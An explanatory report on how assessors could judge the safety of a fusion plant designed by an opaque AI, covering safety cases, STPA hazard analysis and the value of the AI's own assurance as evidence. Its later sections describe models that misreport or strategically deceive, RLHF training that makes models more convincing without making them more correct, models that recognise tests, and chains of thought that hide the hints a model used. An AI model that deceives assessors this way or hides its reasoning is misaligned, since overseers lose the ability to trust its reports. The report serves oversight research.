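# Judging the Safety of a Technology Designed by an AI: What the Model's Word Is Worth and How to Verify the Design

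## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

Before anyone builds a power station, sells a drug or flies an aircraft, an assessor has to judge that it is safe enough. The assessor might be a regulator or a company's own safety board. Assessors have mostly been able to rely on designers who could explain their design, and on a record of similar designs that had worked. They may have neither when an AI system designs something radically new. The design may work on principles that no engineer has used, and the only full explanation of why it is safe may be text that the same AI generated. This report calls the AI's statement that its design is safe, along with any reasons it gives, an assurance. The assessor has to decide what the assurance is worth as evidence, and what else could show that the design is safe to build.

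Amit Sahai, a computer scientist at UCLA, published *We’re gonna need a lot more mathematicians* on 24 September 2026 as a guest post on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog. The essay (Sahai, 2026) describes a future AI system that proposes a nuclear fusion plant with an output of one terawatt, roughly that of a thousand large power reactors. The plant sustains and controls fusion in a way no human had thought of, and robots stand ready to build it. Sahai lists what people would need to find out first: how to contain a failure, what happens to the energy stored in the machine when it shuts down, whether the materials will behave as expected, and which other questions they should be asking. Decades of running similar plants would normally supply some of the answers, but in this case there are no similar plants.

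Before anyone approves construction, Sahai wants whole communities of people to grasp how the design works and on what grounds they could trust it to be safe. This asks for less than it may seem to. Sahai sees no reason for people to repeat by hand what an AI does more reliably, and that includes proving mathematical guarantees. But "a theorem can only exist within a model": a proof about the plant is really a proof about equations that stand for the plant, and somebody has to ask how well the equations fit the machine and what experiments support them. (Tao took a similar line two weeks later: Tao (2026), in *Math 2.0*, gave mathematical understanding a part in keeping real-world applications on course.)

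Sahai also considers the opposite view, that AI systems should handle those questions too and ultimately decide whether to build. He calls this a serious position but objects that decisions of enormous consequence would then rest on reasons no human community understands. His objection is partly about who governs, and it would stand even if the AI's decisions always turned out well. The assessor has the narrower problem of determining whether this plant is safe and how anyone could tell.

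### Two kinds of opacity

The AI and the plant in Sahai's story are both opaque, but in different senses that are easy to confuse. A model like the AI is opaque when nobody can fully determine its actual reasons for an output, either from its text or from its internals. A design like the plant's is opaque when experts can inspect every part of it but cannot explain it as a whole.

Radio chips show that an opaque model can produce a readable design. These chips need small metal structures that carry a signal from one circuit to the next with little loss, and engineers have traditionally drawn them from textbook templates, each with a known function. A short program that applies textbook formulas to such a template is readable, and so is the design it produces. If a language model picks the dimensions instead, as in some recent design tools, the model is opaque, but any radio engineer can still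 see what the structure is for.

*Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?* (Zhou and Sengupta, 2026) describes the reverse case, in which a procedure anyone can follow produces an opaque design. A genetic algorithm chooses which tiles of a grid to fill with metal. It tries many layouts, keeps the better ones, varies them and tries again until one meets the target. The resulting layout looks like a QR code. Such parts work, but few people have studied how, and when one misses its target, engineers have no established method for finding out why. In Sahai's plant, both the design and the model that produced it are opaque.

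An opaque model can help explain an opaque design, though it can also get the explanation partly wrong. Zhou and Sengupta gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 22 layouts as plain text and asked it for an equivalent circuit, meaning an arrangement of ordinary components that would behave the same way. Without a calculator or simulator, the model traced the connections correctly in all 22, but it misjudged the intended frequency of five of the eight layouts that came from a genetic algorithm. The researchers then gave it seven failing layouts to repair, with at most five simulations and twelve changed tiles. It improved all seven and brought five within their targets. The researchers could tell which parts of its explanations were wrong because they had a physics simulation that was independent of the model.

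### Judging a design apart from its designer

NASA accepted a machine-made design on a similar basis twenty years ago. It used two evolutionary algorithms (relatives of the one above) to design antennas for the three satellites of its Space Technology 5 mission. The NASA document *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* reports that engineers built the best antenna from each. The mission's requirements changed during testing, and within a month the team had evolved two new antennas and built and tested prototypes. NASA approved one of them, and it went into space in March 2006. An evolutionary algorithm does not produce reasons for its designs, so the engineers judged the antenna by measuring it against the requirements.

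*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) provides the philosophical basis for this. It argues that when a model's output only guides people towards an idea, which they then justify by other means, the model's opacity has no bearing on whether they are justified. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) applies the same reasoning to engineering. It holds that when an AI designs plans, software or physical artifacts, the origin of the design does not matter, provided the design satisfies verification tools that people have built and assured in the traditional way.

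The proviso matters a great deal, and a fusion plant could fail to meet it in more than one way. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a design may be too original for the tools. An aerodynamic simulator may fail on an airplane whose left and right sides differ, because the simulator's makers never expected such a design. A plant that runs on unfamiliar principles will ordinarily have this problem, and the assessor should assume it does until somebody shows otherwise.

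The checks may also depend on the designer. If the AI wrote the simulation or chose what to test, its mistakes can carry over into the checks. More subtly, trust in the AI can affect how thoroughly people check its work. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025), a paper on generative models in science, replies to Duede that discovery and justification are often intertwined, since people's judgments about how reliable an output is shape what they go on to investigate. An assessor might, for example, test the plant less thoroughly because the AI's last three designs turned out well. That may be reasonable, but the AI's record is then part of the evidence, and somebody has to examine it.

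Finally, the AI may be part of the product. If the plant needs a neural network to steer the fusion reaction from moment to moment, the network is a component of the plant, so the plant itself is partly opaque. Bloomfield and Rushby think near-complete understanding of such components is infeasible. They prefer to surround these components with simpler guards that engineers can fully assure.

### What "safe" means, and the words that go with it

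Nobody can check the statement that the plant is safe on its own. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who write safety standards, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and a tolerable risk is one that society accepts in a given context. The public tends to take "safe" to mean protected from all hazards. According to the guide, this is a misunderstanding, and the word means protected from recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm. The guide recommends avoiding the word where possible, for example by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

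A checkable version must state the use, the conditions and the risk that people are accepting. For example, it might say that when trained staff run the plant at up to one terawatt, on a site where earthquakes stay below a stated strength, the plant has less than a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing anyone outside the fence. (The figures here and in the rest of the example are invented.) An assessor can dispute each part of that claim. The word "recognized" needs particular caution here because nobody has ever run such a plant, and the hazards people recognize may be a small share of those it has.

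A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to harm. Suppose the plant holds its fuel in place with magnet coils, which store a lot of energy. One hazard is that a coil stays fully charged after its cooling stops.

The specification is an exact statement of what the design must and must not do. For this hazard, it might require that when cooling stops, each coil loses 99% of its stored energy within thirty seconds and no part of it exceeds its rated temperature.

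Verification means checking that the design meets the specification. Engineers could calculate from the drawings how fast the coils discharge and compare the result with the specified thirty seconds. Validation means checking that the specification, or a simulation, matches the real world and the real need. Engineers would check whether thirty seconds is soon enough and whether real coils heat up the way the simulated ones do. This matters because a plant that meets its specification can still kill people if the specification left something out. Bloomfield and Rushby note that verification, unlike validation, can in principle be perfectly accurate, and that assumptions about the environment are often the most fault-prone part of the work.

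The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes validating a simulation as comparing its predictions with observations of the real system. For underground waste disposal, where the timescales are too long to test the whole system, the IAEA's glossary states that "models cannot be ‘validated’ for that which cannot be observed". People rely instead on outside review, laboratory and field tests, and comparison with similar materials and rocks. An unbuilt plant presents a similar but milder problem, because engineers can build and test some of its parts.

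Bloomfield and Rushby also say that engineers must show that any part of the system that does not derive from a requirement has no unacceptable effect. Engineers know which parts those are in a conventional plant, but they may not be able to say what a given part of an opaque design is for, so they cannot easily tell whether it derives from a requirement.

A safety case collects all this into a written argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Here is one in miniature:

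- Claim: when cooling stops, a coil discharges without overheating.
- Argument: each coil has two discharge circuits, and either one can drain it in time, so the coil overheats only if both fail together.
- Evidence: engineers charged a full-size coil, disconnected one circuit and cut the cooling. They did this 200 times, alternating the circuits, and each time the coil drained within thirty seconds and stayed below its rated temperature.

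Setting out the case this way helps an assessor find its weak points. The tests support the statement that either circuit can do the job, but only for one coil on a test stand. They don't support the assumption that the two circuits will rarely fail together, since a flood or a shared power supply could disable both. The claim also covers only one hazard, while a full safety case arranges many such steps in a hierarchy under one top claim about the whole plant. An AI's assurance alone supplies the top claim and perhaps some of the argument. Whether it also counts as evidence depends on how often such assurances turn out to be true.

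### The fusion plant and its 5%

An invented version of Sahai's plant helps show what each check can do. An opaque model designed the plant, and the model's output includes a statement that the plant is safe. Engineers can inspect every drawing but cannot explain how the whole plant works. Before any checks, the assessor gives a 5% chance that the plant has a serious hidden fault, meaning a flaw that could kill people beyond the site and that no human has noticed.

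The 5% is an illustration, not an estimate from data. It expresses a degree of belief, as when Bloomfield and Rushby say that 95% confidence in a system's assurance leaves a 5% chance that the system contains faults. Their figure describes a system that has already gone through the full traditional process, so 5% is, if anything, too low for an unchecked design.

The figure means that, among twenty designs that looked like this one, the assessor would expect about one to have a serious hidden fault. It is not the chance of an accident in any one year, because a fault can lie dormant for decades or show itself in the first week. One in twenty is far too many for a machine this powerful, but it is no reason to discard the design. Each check should then raise the figure if it finds trouble and lower it if it finds none. The more likely the check was to catch a real fault, the more a clean result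 should lower the figure.

### Two answers to test

One answer to the assessor, from Sahai, is that people must understand the design before they approve it. This largely matches engineering tradition. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the central tenet of the approach behind today's safety-critical computer systems as "near-complete understanding" of how a system works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with them.

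The other answer is that enough evidence from outside the system will do. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Open-Box Fallacy* that insight into a system's mechanism is useful evidence but should not be the decisive condition for using it. A system whose workings are opaque can still be checked from outside for a narrow use. Hospitals and licensing bodies let a surgeon operate without a theory of her cognition, relying instead on examinations, supervised practice, records of outcomes and the power to withdraw her licence. Konrad and colleagues would require the equivalents for AI: a defined domain of use, independent checks, monitoring after release, an accountable party, a route of appeal and a means of revocation. In a high-stakes domain, they would withhold approval if any one of these were missing, however strong the rest.

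Their subject is AI systems used in places like hospitals, banks and courts, so the opacity they defend is that of the model. Sahai does not ask anyone to understand the AI, so the two positions are compatible on that point and disagree only about opaque designs. The surgeon comparison is weaker for designs, because a surgeon's colleagues understand the operation even if they cannot inspect her mind. Monitoring and revocation also depend on catching early failures, and the early failure of a terawatt machine could be the disaster itself. Still, the pixelated chip parts worked before anybody could explain them, and a community of experts can understand a design thoroughly and be wrong about it. The remaining dispute is whether proofs, calculations and tests could ever be enough for a machine when nobody can explain how it works, or whether, without that explanation, nobody could know that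 they had tested the right things.

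## Listing what could go wrong with a design nobody has seen before

Deciding what to test starts with a list of hazards, and any gap in the list carries through to the checks that follow. Take a hundred designs like the fusion plant. At the assumed 5%, five of them have a serious hidden fault. Suppose the assessor's list would lead people to four of those five, and the later checks are perfect but look only for what is on the list. Ninety-six designs then pass, and one of them can still kill people beyond the site. The assessor's figure has dropped from 5% to about 1%, and more checks against the same list won't lower it further. (The "four of five" is invented, and a real assessor would not know the true share.)

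The AI that designed the plant can also write a hazard list, probably within minutes, but the assessor should write their own before reading it. People who have just read a list are likely to think of more items of the same kind. Comparing the two lists is also more informative if they were written independently.

### What counts as the plant

Safety engineers begin by drawing a system boundary. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) describes this practice, based on doctoral work among safety researchers at the University of York. The boundary usually encloses the parts of the world that the designer controls, and everything else is the environment. Engineers who draw it too tightly never address some of the risks they are responsible for, while drawing it too widely makes them answer for risks they can do nothing about.

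The system to be analyzed includes the fusion plant's coils, cooling and control room, but not the weather or the nearest town. It is harder to decide whether the system includes the AI that designed the plant. It does if operators will keep asking the AI what an alarm means, or if the AI will send updates to the control software, even though the AI appears on none of the drawings.

According to Long, engineers normally judge a system only in the environment it was meant for, and they usually consider harm from intended use rather than adversarial use. Leaving out adversarial use is risky for a new energy source because it can exclude the worst hazard before anyone has considered it.

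Long's main argument is about AI systems themselves. Long argues that anyone who tries to apply these methods to a highly capable AI runs into unsolved scientific problems, which researchers study under the name of agent foundations (roughly, the theory of what agents and goals are). Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that safety cases in aviation and nuclear engineering rely on clear boundaries, stable designs and known failure modes, and that modern AI systems have none of these. An AI-designed power plant is somewhere in between. Once the drawings are final, it has a clear boundary and a stable design, but its failure modes are unknown. If a neural network controls the fusion reaction, the problem Long describes also arises within the plant.

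### Magnet cooling, step by step

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Older methods are mostly used to find components that might fail. STPA is also used to find accidents in which every component works as intended but the combination is dangerous. One example in the handbook is the Mars Polar Lander, whose legs produced false signals as they unfolded. This was expected, but nobody had included it in the software requirements, so the software treated the signals as a landing and shut off the engines 40 meters above the surface.

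To apply the method to the invented plant's magnets, suppose the coils are superconducting, so they carry current without resistance as long as they stay very cold. If a coil warms up, its resistance returns and its own current starts to heat it. A controller monitors the cooling and can trigger a discharge, which sends the coil's energy out through one of two circuits.

In step 1, the analysts list the losses people could suffer, such as lives, the plant itself or the power supply. Then they list the hazards, which are states of the whole plant that could lead to those losses under the worst outside conditions. One hazard is "the plant releases stored energy outside its intended path." A more specific version is the hazard from the previous section, a coil that stays charged after its cooling stops. The analysts can restate a hazard as a constraint, such as "when cooling stops, the coil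 must discharge before it overheats." Leveson and Thomas advise against listing more than about seven to ten top-level hazards, partly because gaps are harder to see in a long list.

In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls what. Operators supervise the controller, the controller commands the discharge switches, and the switches act on the coils. Information about temperature and coolant flow travels back up. The drawing also records the controller's "process model", the representation of the plant's state on which it bases its commands.

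**Step 3: unsafe control actions.** For each order the controller can give, the analysts go through four ways in which it could be unsafe.

| How the discharge order could be unsafe | Example | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | Cooling stops in one coil and no order follows | The coil overheats |
| The controller gives it in the wrong situation | One coil discharges while its neighbors stay at full current | Unequal magnetic forces strain the supports |
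| The controller gives it too early, too late or out of order | The order comes forty seconds after cooling stops | The coil overheats before it has drained |
| The order ends too soon or lasts too long | The controller reconnects a coil with half its energy left | The remaining energy heats a coil that is already warm |

In step 4, the analysts identify **loss scenarios** by working backwards from each row to its causes. For example, the controller might give no order when the cooling has stopped because it infers the flow from the speed of the pump, and the pump is turning normally against a blocked pipe. The sensor accurately measures the pump's speed, but not the flow.

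They also ask why a correct order might have no effect. The discharge switches might draw power from the same supply as the cooling pumps, so a power failure would both stop the cooling and prevent the discharge. Leveson and Thomas describe a real case from 2013. An aircraft had valves to clear smoke from a malfunctioning battery, but the malfunction also shut down the unit that powered the smoke-removal system.

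Much of this works on an opaque design. The analysts can trace orders and signals without knowing why the fusion reaction is stable. The second row of the table is harder to fill in, because nobody can say when a discharge would be dangerous without knowing what the coils are doing for the rest of the plant at that moment. With an opaque design, there may be nobody who can explain that.

### How complete the list can be

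Leveson and Thomas call STPA's four categories of unsafe control action provably complete, but analysts still have to supply the situations and causes within each category, and no proof covers those. Leveson also reports that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the accident scenarios they found and many more. That is a strong record, though it comes from the method's creator and does not show how much all the methods missed. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal procedure for the last step, partly to give analysts a way to review how complete the scenarios are and find the gaps.

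The handbook acknowledges that a control structure doesn't usually show purely physical relationships, such as which parts are close together or how a fire would spread. These relationships mattered in a real accident involving magnet cooling at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, near Geneva. On 19 September 2008, an electrical fault during tests produced an arc that punctured the enclosure around the liquid helium cooling the magnets. Physics World reported that about two tonnes of helium escaped at first and another four later. The pressure pushed several of the magnets' casings out of place and broke their anchors in the concrete floor.

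CERN had analyzed this kind of event beforehand but had underestimated its size. The engineer Maciej Chorowski revisited the analysis in a CERN seminar, *Update of the cryogenic risk analysis following the 19 September 2008 incident*. The helium had flowed into the surrounding vacuum enclosure about ten times as fast as in the "maximum credible incident" the earlier analysis was based on. CERN (2018) describes a revised worst case and new relief devices that make the area through which helium can escape eight times as large. The people involved understood their machine far better than anyone would understand the fusion plant.

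Established industries learned much of what is on their hazard lists from accidents like this one. The first plant of its kind has no such history. *Your Book Review*, an essay on Wellock's history of nuclear safety, describes how even the early nuclear power industry had this problem. Its first fifteen years passed without a major accident, which left engineers with little data for predicting the next failure.

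People can sometimes foresee an accident without such a record. The usual example is Norman Rasmussen's 1975 reactor safety study, which is said to have predicted several details of the Three Mile Island accident that earlier experts had not. *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study*, a post examining this claim, concludes that the case has little relevance to whether people can know what to do about AI. It is more relevant to power plants, but its relevance there is still limited, because Rasmussen's team was studying reactors that already existed and whose workings engineers could explain.

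The assessor can still use past experience to judge the familiar parts of the fusion plant, because its pumps, pipes and high-voltage switches will fail in ordinary ways. For the unfamiliar parts, a better starting point is an inventory of everything that could do harm: each store of energy, each toxic or radioactive material, and each way these could escape. People can draw up most of that inventory without knowing how the plant works. At CERN, such an inventory would have included the helium, though not how fast it would flow.

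### The question nobody asked

*The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, a 2020 story by the AI alignment writer John Wentworth, illustrates the problem of an incomplete list of risks. Wentworth imagines asking GPT-N, a future successor of the language model GPT-3, to design a cheap, simple fusion generator that he could build in his garage to power his house. The design works as promised. He shares the plans online, and soon people everywhere have cheap, clean power.

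At no point did it occur to him to ask whether someone could easily turn the generator into a bomb. GPT-N would have said yes, but he didn't ask, so it had no reason to mention it. With the design in wide use, somebody eventually works it out, and from then on anyone can build a thermonuclear warhead in a garage. (Nobody can recall the plans once they are public.)

Wentworth concludes that nobody should call a system safe if it stays harmless only when people think to ask the right questions. He argues that a table saw's dangers are obvious, so it is usually fine to leave safety to the user. Powerful AI, however, is meant to solve problems too complicated for people, and people are least likely to see the dangers in those problems. He would rather have the AI's designers deal with safety once, at the start, than have every user deal with it every time.

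One of the readers who objected in the comments thought the conclusion too strong. This commenter suspected that accident rates have been falling for centuries as people learned how accidents happen and took more care, and saw no reason why this could not continue with AI. Wentworth had compared each use of the system to a roll of the dice, one of which must eventually come out badly, and the commenter replied that people may roll less and less often.

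Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the world has a 1% chance every year of overlooking a disastrous use of some design. The chance that this happens at least once in a century is about 63%. If the yearly chance starts at 1% but halves every year, the total for all time stays below 2%. Which case is closer to the truth depends on whether people survive their mistakes well enough to learn from them. They usually have with table saws and aircraft, but the first accident at a terawatt plant may do too much damage for people to recover and learn from it.

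Another commenter argued that the story is really about misuse. The AI did what its user wanted and the generator had no defect, so the remedy would be to control who has access to dangerous technology. Someone replied that restricting access is necessary but not enough, since a small group of well-meaning people could also ask for a generator and forget to ask about bombs. Another objection was practical. Besides getting a design, anyone building a weapon has to obtain the materials and hide the work.

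Misuse still belongs on the list, although the misuse objection does affect who has to act. An engineer can fix a coil that overheats, but a generator that can also be used as a bomb may need guards, inspectors or a decision not to publish the design. The assessor has to know about either problem before approving the design. Wentworth's claim is less discouraging for an assessor than for his man in the garage, because an assessor's job is to ask questions, and an assessor has time and colleagues to help. But even an assessor cannot be sure of asking the right ones, as Wentworth's point applies to people in general.

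### A fusion plant that secretly makes plutonium

Real fusion plants may have a hazard much like the one in the story. The most common designs release large numbers of neutrons, which an operator could secretly use to turn uranium into plutonium for weapons. The plant would correctly pass an ordinary acceptance test of its normal operation, but the test would not reveal this hazard because nobody puts uranium into the plant during it.

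Glaser, Goldston and Huber (2025), in *Detectability of Covert Fissile Material Production in Nuclear Fusion Reactors*, studied how inspectors could catch an operator secretly making fissile material from uranium. Some of the uranium would inevitably split, and the fragments would give off antineutrinos, particles that no practical shielding can stop. They simulated a 1,500-megawatt plant with a one-tonne detector 25 meters away. The detector is made of a plastic that gives off light when charged particles pass through it. When an antineutrino hits a proton in the plastic, it produces a positron and a neutron, which the detector registers close together in space and time. That pairing rules out most false signals.

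Cosmic rays still cause some false signals. The plant's own materials can too, because they become radioactive and emit antineutrinos even in legitimate use. But most of those antineutrinos have too little energy for the detector to register, and the rest have a different spread of energies from those produced by fission. In the simulation, the detector clearly picked up the production in one month of about 8 kilograms of plutonium, the amount that nuclear inspectors treat as significant.

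Slower production is harder to rule out. If a month passed without any sign of fission, inspectors could conclude that total production was at most 0.9 kilograms in the quieter version of the plant and 2.4 in the noisier one, which creates more background. Over a longer period *t*, the limit on the daily rate falls in proportion to 1/√*t*, but the total is the rate multiplied by the time, so the limit on the total rises in proportion to √*t*. After 237 days in the noisier version, or 1,609 in the quieter one, the detector alone could no longer exclude a total of 8 kilograms, and inspectors would need other evidence.

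The study appeared in *Physical Review Applied* in June 2026. Phelan (2026) reported in *Fusion Power's Newest Problem Is People Secretly Making Nukes* that the researchers accept that both the problem and the detector are a long way off. The result also depends on calculation, because nobody has measured the antineutrinos from uranium split by neutrons as energetic as these. It doesn't carry over directly to the invented plant. A terawatt plant of the same type would produce several hundred times as many neutrons, and the background from its radioactive materials would grow to match, but the signal from 8 kilograms of plutonium would be no stronger.

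People found this hazard by asking about it. Glaser and Goldston wrote about the misuse of fusion plants as early as 2012. The detector study began when Owen Webster of North Carolina State University asked whether anyone could detect a fusion plant from its neutrinos. Long says assessors usually consider only intended use. Such an assessor would have no reason to ask about misuse or detection, or to leave room for a detector in the plans.

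### Asking the model for more

Wentworth's user could have asked GPT-N for every way the generator might hurt people, including through deliberate misuse, without thinking of bombs in particular. After finishing the human list, an assessor should ask the AI that designed the plant the same question. The assessor can also ask narrower questions, such as what each part is for, what would happen if it were missing, and which cells of the STPA table the analysts have left empty. The model's answers might include a helium leak that could reach the discharge switches, a physical connection that the control diagram does not show.

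Each hazard the model names is useful whether or not the model is trustworthy, because engineers can check it themselves. If the model warns that a leak from a pipe could reach nearby switches, they can look at the distance between them and calculate what a leak would do. If the warning is wrong, they have lost only the afternoon they spent checking it.

The model's statement that there are no more hazards is weak evidence that its list is complete. The model presumably designed the plant to avoid the dangers it recognized, so any serious fault that remains is likely to come from something it overlooked. It may well overlook the same thing when it writes the list. Asking again until nothing new appears shows only that the model can't name any more hazards.

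Comparing the two lists seems to give an estimate of how many hazards are missing from both. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking and releasing one catch and then checking what share of a second catch is marked. Suppose the assessor's team lists 24 hazards and the model lists 30, with 18 on both lists. The model found 18 of the team's 24, or three quarters. If its 30 hazards are also three quarters of the total, the total is 40. The two lists together contain 36, so about four are missing.

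The estimate is probably too low because it assumes the model can find the hazards the team missed as easily as the ones the team caught. The model learned from much the same textbooks and accident reports as the engineers, so both will tend to find the familiar hazards and miss the strange ones, which makes their lists overlap more than independent lists would. Two identical lists would give an estimate of no missing hazards, even if both had left out a serious one. Many hazards that appear on only one list are good evidence that more are missing, but close agreement is weak evidence that none are. The model might also identify a hazard and leave it off its list, so the team also needs to establish when it can believe the model's answers.

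## How much the model's own assurance is worth

The answer an assessor would most like to believe is the model's statement that the plant is safe. There is a short argument for giving that statement almost no weight, however many reasons come with it:

1. A statement is evidence for a claim only so far as the speaker would have said something else had the claim been false.
2. Whether the model would have called a faulty plant unsafe depends on what leads it to write "this is safe". A thorough check of the design might do so, and so might a tendency to reassure people.
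3. The assessor can find out which it was by examining the model's actual reasons and judging whether they are good. Failing that, the assessor can look at how often the model's statements about similar designs turned out to be true.
4. With an opaque model and a radically new design, the assessor can do neither.
5. So the assessor has no grounds for more confidence in the plant after reading the assurance than before.

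Premise 1 follows from the rules of probability and is hard to dispute. Premise 4 is the weak one, because both routes are usually available to some degree. The conclusion is also slightly too strong. A model that can design the plant presumably knows a lot about how it could fail, so its word is probably worth something even to an assessor who cannot measure how much.

### What the statement does to the 5%

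At the assumed 5%, fifty of a thousand designs like the fusion plant have a serious hidden fault and 950 are sound. If the model calls every sound design safe, how much its assurance is worth depends only on its false-safe rate, the share of faulty designs that it also calls safe.

| False-safe rate | Faulty designs among those the model calls safe | Chance of a fault after the assurance |
|---|---|---|
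| 10% | 5 of 955 | 0.52% |
| 50% | 25 of 975 | 2.6% |
| 100% | 50 of 1,000 | 5% |

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. With *f* for the false-safe rate, it gives:

chance of a fault = 0.05*f* / (0.05*f* + 0.95)

The value of a model's assurance depends on how much more likely the model is to pass a sound design than a faulty one. If it calls every design safe, the chance of a fault stays at 5%. Too much caution also makes its assurance less valuable. If it passes 10% of faulty designs but only half of the sound ones, a design it calls safe has a 1.0% chance of a fault, compared with 0.52% if it passed all the sound ones.

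The formula does not include the length or polish of the model's explanation. A hundred pages of argument lower the figure only if the model would have had trouble writing a hundred equally convincing pages about a faulty plant. The model must also pass very few faulty designs before its assurance can count for much on its own. To bring the 5% down to one in a thousand, it would have to pass fewer than 2% of them.

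### Why nobody knows the rate

To measure the false-safe rate, somebody has to show the model designs already known to be faulty and count how many it calls safe. Engineers know which pump and bridge designs are faulty, but nobody knows this for plants that run on unfamiliar principles, which is why the assessor is asking the model.

Engineers can get some evidence of how often the model misses faults by planting them. They take a design they believe to be sound, introduce a fault (such as running both discharge circuits off one power supply), and check whether the model detects it. This is well worth doing, but it takes many trials. To be 95% confident that the model misses fewer than 2% of planted faults, they would need it to detect about 150 in a row.

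Planted faults are also limited to those a human has thought of, whereas the assessor's 5% is about faults that no human has noticed. Suppose half of those hidden faults resemble the planted ones, and the model passes 10% of them, but it cannot recognize the other half and passes them all. Its overall rate is then 55%, and its assurance leaves a 2.8% chance of a fault. Using only the 10% rate from the planted-fault tests would have given 0.52%. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a research report from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, also reports that recent models recognize tests more often than earlier ones did, so good test results may not carry over to real use.

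A lie detector for AI models would run into the same obstacle. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers cannot establish a detector's error rate without examples they can confidently label as honest or deceptive, and that they currently lack such examples. For example, a model trained to give wrong answers to any user named Alice probably does so by reflex, with no plan to make Alice believe anything. A model that plays a deceptive character may simply be following instructions. A prompt intended to make a model lie can also change what the model takes to be true, in which case its false statement is honest. Smith and colleagues think several workarounds would help but would not be enough. If a developer reports that its detector found no deception in the fusion plant's safety argument, the assessor should ask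 what the detector misses, but the developer probably cannot answer.

### How a model comes to call a faulty plant safe

The model may have no information about the fault. Ideally it would say so, and models do often decline to answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how this works in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model whose internal activity the researchers partly traced. The model declines by default, but when it recognizes a person's name, internal activity representing a "known entity" switches that default off. Sometimes this happens with a name the model recognizes but has no other information about, and it then invents an answer. When the researchers forced the default off, the model claimed quite consistently that Michael Batkin, a name it did not recognize, was a chess player. The study covered names, not machinery, but a plant made of familiar-sounding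 parts might well trigger the same kind of error.

Training may also have rewarded the model for sounding right. Developers commonly train models on human ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct, then compared their judgments with the known answers. RLHF made the model more convincing but no better at the tasks. People's rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24.1% on a set of reading questions and by 18.3% on programming problems.

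Those results came from 2024 models and hurried judges, whereas a regulator would have months. But the problem does not depend on haste, because ratings can penalize only the mistakes that raters catch. If no rater can detect a fault, the model gets the same reward for saying "this is safe" whether the statement is true or false, and nothing in this kind of training pushes the false-safe rate for such faults below 100%.

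The model may also misreport. Its internal activity represents a fault or a doubt, but the text it gives the assessor omits or contradicts this. The worst version is what Smith and colleagues call strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome. There are less sinister versions, such as a summary that leaves out the caveats.

The assessor needs to distinguish misreports from gaps in the model's knowledge of physics because they have different remedies. Looking inside the model may expose a misreport, but it cannot expose a gap, which engineers will have to find by checking the design or running it on a test stand.

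### Reasons the assessor cannot judge

The garage fusion generator in Wentworth's story did its damage because nobody asked whether it could be turned into a bomb. A reader later raised a harder case with Wentworth, in which somebody does ask, and the AI says it could not and gives reasons. A person who cannot evaluate those reasons has gained nothing by asking the right question. The reader thought this problem alone defeated the idea of having an AI suggest what to ask.

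Wentworth agreed and added further problems, each of which he also thought sufficient. One was the "Gell-Mann amnesia" effect, in which people notice a newspaper's mistakes about their own field but still trust it on everything else. Another was that engineering by trial and error works only if people can undo each mistake, and acting on malicious advice even once could leave them unable to do so.

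The reader's point is right about the reasons as a whole, but an assessor can usually consider them one at a time. Suppose the model claims that no coil will overheat because each discharge circuit can drain a coil in thirty seconds, the two circuits share no power supply, and a certain property of the fusion reaction keeps the neighboring coils steady during a discharge. Engineers can check the circuits and power supplies from the drawings, but they can't judge the claim about the fusion reaction. The reasons are still useful because the engineers now know exactly which claim they are taking on trust and can look for an experiment that bears on it.

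They should not accept the third claim on the strength of the first two. Textbooks cover circuits and power supplies, and raters could catch a model's mistakes about them, so a model is likely to get them right. That success is weak evidence that it is right about a reaction no textbook covers.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Many current models write out their reasoning in a text called a chain of thought before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness as how closely the steps in this text match the reasoning the model actually used. Researchers cannot easily observe that reasoning, so many introduce something to influence the model's answer and check whether the text mentions that influence.

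*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a prominent experiment of this kind, which Anthropic researchers published in 2025. They added six types of hints to multiple-choice questions, including a user's suggested answer and an answer hidden in metadata, and looked at the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Explanations that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it. When the researchers trained models with rewards for exploiting hints, the models relied on them more but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

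Young tested the six types of hint on twelve models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. Unfaithfulness is therefore common but varies widely, so an assessor should want figures for the specific model involved. These figures are rough, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates as much as 12.9 percentage points apart.

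Models acknowledged a user's suggestion only 53.9% of the time. This is the hint an assessor is most likely to give by accident, for example by mentioning that the ministry hopes to start building in spring. An assessor can guard against this by submitting the same drawings twice, once described as a project everybody wants and once as a rival's design that everybody doubts. If the model's verdict changes, something other than the drawings affected it.

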